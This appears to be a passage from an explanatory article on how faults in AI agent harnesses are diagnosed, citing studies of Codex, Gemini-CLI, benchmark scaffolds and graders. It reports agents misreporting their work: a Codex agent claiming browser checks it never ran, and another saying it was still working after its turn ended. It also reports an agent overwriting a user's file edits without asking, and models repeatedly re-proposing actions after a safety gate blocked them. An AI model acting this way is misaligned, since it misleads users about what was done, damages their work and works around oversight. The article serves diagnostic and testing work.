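| Hang | 9 | Codex remained in its "working" state after a command timed out |

Some of these bugs involve changed actions. In one report, Gemini-CLI passed a commit message through a shell, which treated text in backticks as a command and removed it. Another 49 reports involve replies that didn't fit the format the parser expected. The total of 255 therefore includes faults that comparing actions could find, but Chen and colleagues don't count those separately.

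Unexpected tool arguments from the model led to different symptoms in different harnesses. They caused crashes in 11 of 12 LangChain reports, retry loops in 13 of 29 Gemini-CLI reports, and error messages in 5 of 7 CrewAI reports. The retry loops occurred because Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again. Someone who looked only at the symptoms could easily conclude that the models had different weaknesses.

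### Immature harness interfaces

Chen and colleagues attribute 23 bugs to an "immature harness interface", where the model takes a valid action but the harness can't properly coordinate it, end it or recover from it. All 23 come from the two command-line products, including 13 crashes in Gemini-CLI and five hangs in Codex.

Codex issue 4337 shows why a time limit alone may not be enough. The model ran an ordinary shell command, which started a second process. When the command timed out, Codex killed the main process but left the second one running. The second process held open the pipes through which Codex reads a command's output, so Codex kept waiting for them to close and never reported the timeout to the model.

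The action was valid and arrived correctly, so the fault is in the harness. A small test can reproduce the conditions without a model by running `sleep 600 & wait`, which starts a ten-minute background process and waits for it. A harness with a ten-second limit should return a timeout shortly after ten seconds. If it returns only after ten minutes, it probably killed the shell but left `sleep` running with the pipes open. A list of surviving processes would confirm this.

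### Checks that the model never ran

In Codex issue 6562, the agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to the tools it needed to do this, and Codex had no record of any such calls. The claims read like a careful account of real testing, so someone who saw only the final reply had little reason to doubt them.

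Comparing emitted calls with executed actions finds no mismatch here, because there was no call to compare. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the agent's claims against the record of the run. If the agent claims to have inspected a request, the record should contain a call that could have inspected it and a result that supports the claim.

A call missing from the harness's log isn't quite enough to blame the model, since a parser can lose the call before it is logged. The model's raw output would show whether it made the call. Even without that output, the model's lack of access to the tools in Codex 6562 makes it much more likely that it invented the check.

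Fabricated claims of this type account for 20 of the 255 reports, and 18 of those are silent errors. A harness can't prevent a model from making a false claim, but it can show the user the agent's summary alongside a list of the commands that ran.

### Who should fix the fault

Users mostly want changes to the harness. In 168 of the 255 reports, they complained about the harness or submitted a code change for it. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116, they responded without settling where the fix belonged, and in 38 they didn't respond at all.

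Open disagreement is less common than these totals suggest. Users blamed or tried to change the harness while developers blamed the model in only 19 reports, ten of which involve a model ignoring its instructions. More often, nobody settles whether the harness or the model is at fault. Users submitted code for 114 of the bugs, but developers merged a fix in only 43 of those cases. Users may favour harness fixes partly because they can edit open-source code but can't retrain the model.

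In Codex issue 5807, a user complained that the agent had overwritten their changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that Codex record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". A better model would notice the user's changes, but a version check could protect the file when the model doesn't.

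In Codex issue 10828, the agent said it was continuing to work, but its turn had already ended and it did no more work. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer replied that there was little to do except train the model better. Training may be the only way to stop the agent from making such false claims, but the harness can detect that a turn has ended and could tell the user.

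Chen and colleagues propose saving the model response that triggered a bug and replaying it through the repaired harness. For the overwritten file, a tester would change the file by hand and then replay the recorded edit, without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake. If the repaired harness stops the edit, the protection works. This test doesn't show what the model would do after receiving the warning. To find that out, the tester has to let the model continue from that point several times.

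### What the model is shown

Faults on the way back to the model can lead it to make a bad decision, which the harness then carries out correctly. Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, describe a harness *H* as five components:

*H* = (*O*, *A*, *G*, *R*, *L*)

- *O* determines which observations the model sees.
- *A* is the set of actions available to it.
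- *G* allows or blocks each action.
- *R* rewrites the history shown to the model after a failure or correction.
- *L* determines what the log keeps.

Comparing intended and executed actions doesn't test *O* or *R*, and gaps in *L* can hide the evidence needed to examine them.

The silent error in Codex issue 5957 is a fault in *O*. After the agent had edited several files in a Java project, Codex replaced the long conversation with a short summary that left out the edits. The agent then produced a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started. Any wrong call it made next would count as a model error, even though the harness had removed the information it needed.

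To determine whether the summary caused the failure, a developer needs the full history and the exact text the model received after summarization. They can add the missing edits to the summary, resume the run from that point several times, and compare the results with an equal number of attempts using the original summary. If the agent continues its work only when the summary includes the edits, the original summary caused the failure.

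### How the harness changes a model's expectations

Yi and Song tried to measure such effects by giving one model the same task through six harness designs. The raw harness showed everything. The others presented parsed error messages, blocked risky actions, shortened the history of repairs, recorded only some checks, or left out resource-intensive ones. At each step, the model described the state of the task, the likely failure, the known constraints, several numerical forecasts and the next action. It then used this description to imagine the next step, and no new actions ran in a live environment.

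They calculated the distance between the model's descriptions under two harnesses as a weighted sum:

*D* = 0.30*D*ₛₜₐₜₑ + 0.15*D*failure + 0.25*D*constraints + 0.25*D*numbers + 0.05*D*action

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. On eight small coding tasks, the distance between the raw harness and the one with parsed errors was 0.479 after five imagined steps. But the constraints and action parts were already close to 1 at the first step, and together they contributed almost 0.30 of the 0.479.

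These two parts probably overstate the disagreement. The action part compares only the first eight tokens of each recommendation after some standardisation, so "run the tests" and "execute the test suite" may count as completely different. The other three parts, rescaled to their own 0-to-1 range, had distances between about 0.13 and 0.26. Yi and Song also made a better comparison by grouping actions into six broad categories. Recommendations fell into a different category from those under the raw harness 32% to 60% of the time, depending on the harness.

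Even these figures lack a baseline, because Yi and Song don't report how much a model's answers vary when the harness stays the same. A model can answer the same text differently each time, so running each harness twice with different random seeds would show how much of the distance comes from the harness. Their tables also give two different values, 0.154 and 0.487, for what appears to be the same measurement of the harness that blocks risky actions.

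When Yi and Song restored the repair history that the harness had hidden, the distance between the model's descriptions and those under the raw harness rose from 0.402 to 0.533. They interpret this as evidence that the harness had concealed disagreement. But if the missing history had caused the original difference, restoring it should have brought the descriptions closer together. A simpler explanation is that the added text itself changed the model's answers. On Terminal-Bench, the same addition made almost no difference.

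In 42 of the 60 cases where the harness blocked a high-risk action on Terminal-Bench, the model proposed another of the same type within three steps. A safety rule can therefore work correctly while the model keeps trying to get the same thing done. How much the model or the wording of the harness's message contributes to this depends on what the message said. A tester could compare a bare notice that the action was blocked with one that gives the reason and suggests a permitted alternative. The tester should also include tasks that can be completed safely, because repeated attempts are less surprising when the task seems to require the forbidden action.

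### What reading the logs adds

Many of these failures leave traces in a run's logs, but people have to look for them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They used a language model to search selected logs for specified behaviours and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

A scaffold that came with TAU-bench (also written τ-bench), a customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples to follow, and some of them were actual tasks from the benchmark. A model could therefore score well because it had seen the answers. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this serious fault only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold from their results.

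The scores from those runs would be invalid even if every action arrived unchanged. A tester can establish the leak by comparing the examples in the prompt with the benchmark's tasks. To measure the leak's effect, the tester would have to rerun the scaffold with examples from outside the benchmark.

The logs also contained conflicting instructions. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models put an explanation where the empty answer belonged, which lowered their scores. A model can't follow both instructions, so the people who combined them are mainly to blame. Reading the complete prompt reveals the conflict, and rerunning the task without one of the instructions would show how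 much the conflict lowers scores.

Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as crashed browsers and unavailable files in roughly 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks. The obstacles did not necessarily cause those failures, since on two of the benchmarks nearly every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Judging an obstacle's effect requires comparing how often it occurs in failed and successful runs, and preferably rerunning the task without it.

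Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which faults outside the model made it look less capable:

| Evaluation | Fault | Reported effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, a set of software tasks from the research organisation METR | A bug in the scoring | Underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% | Score the stored results again |
| CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research | The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers | Underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% | Score the stored answers with a suitable range |
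| A cybersecurity evaluation | Missing Python packages | Installing them improved performance by 10% | Rerun the agent with the packages installed |

The two scoring faults are easy to confirm because the agent's work is already finished. Missing packages change what an agent can do and what it tries next, so measuring their effect requires new runs.

A tool can also receive the right action and carry it out incorrectly. In one of the faulty τ-Bench Airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes the price but not the cabin. Even if the agent calls the right tool with the right arguments and the call arrives intact, the passenger won't get the upgrade. Calling the tool directly and comparing the booking before and after would expose the fault without running a model.

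Refusals leave even fewer actions to compare. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated some models' cyber capabilities because the models refused tasks outright or quietly stopped trying, and the benchmark counted both as failures. A model's messages can reveal a refusal, but finding out whether the model could have done the task requires another run in which it attempts the task.

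Kirgis and colleagues recommend recording the instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and each call, result and error. The record should also include what the grader received and the rules it applied. Language models can search these logs quickly, but people still need to check the models' conclusions. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, while human reviewers found 25.
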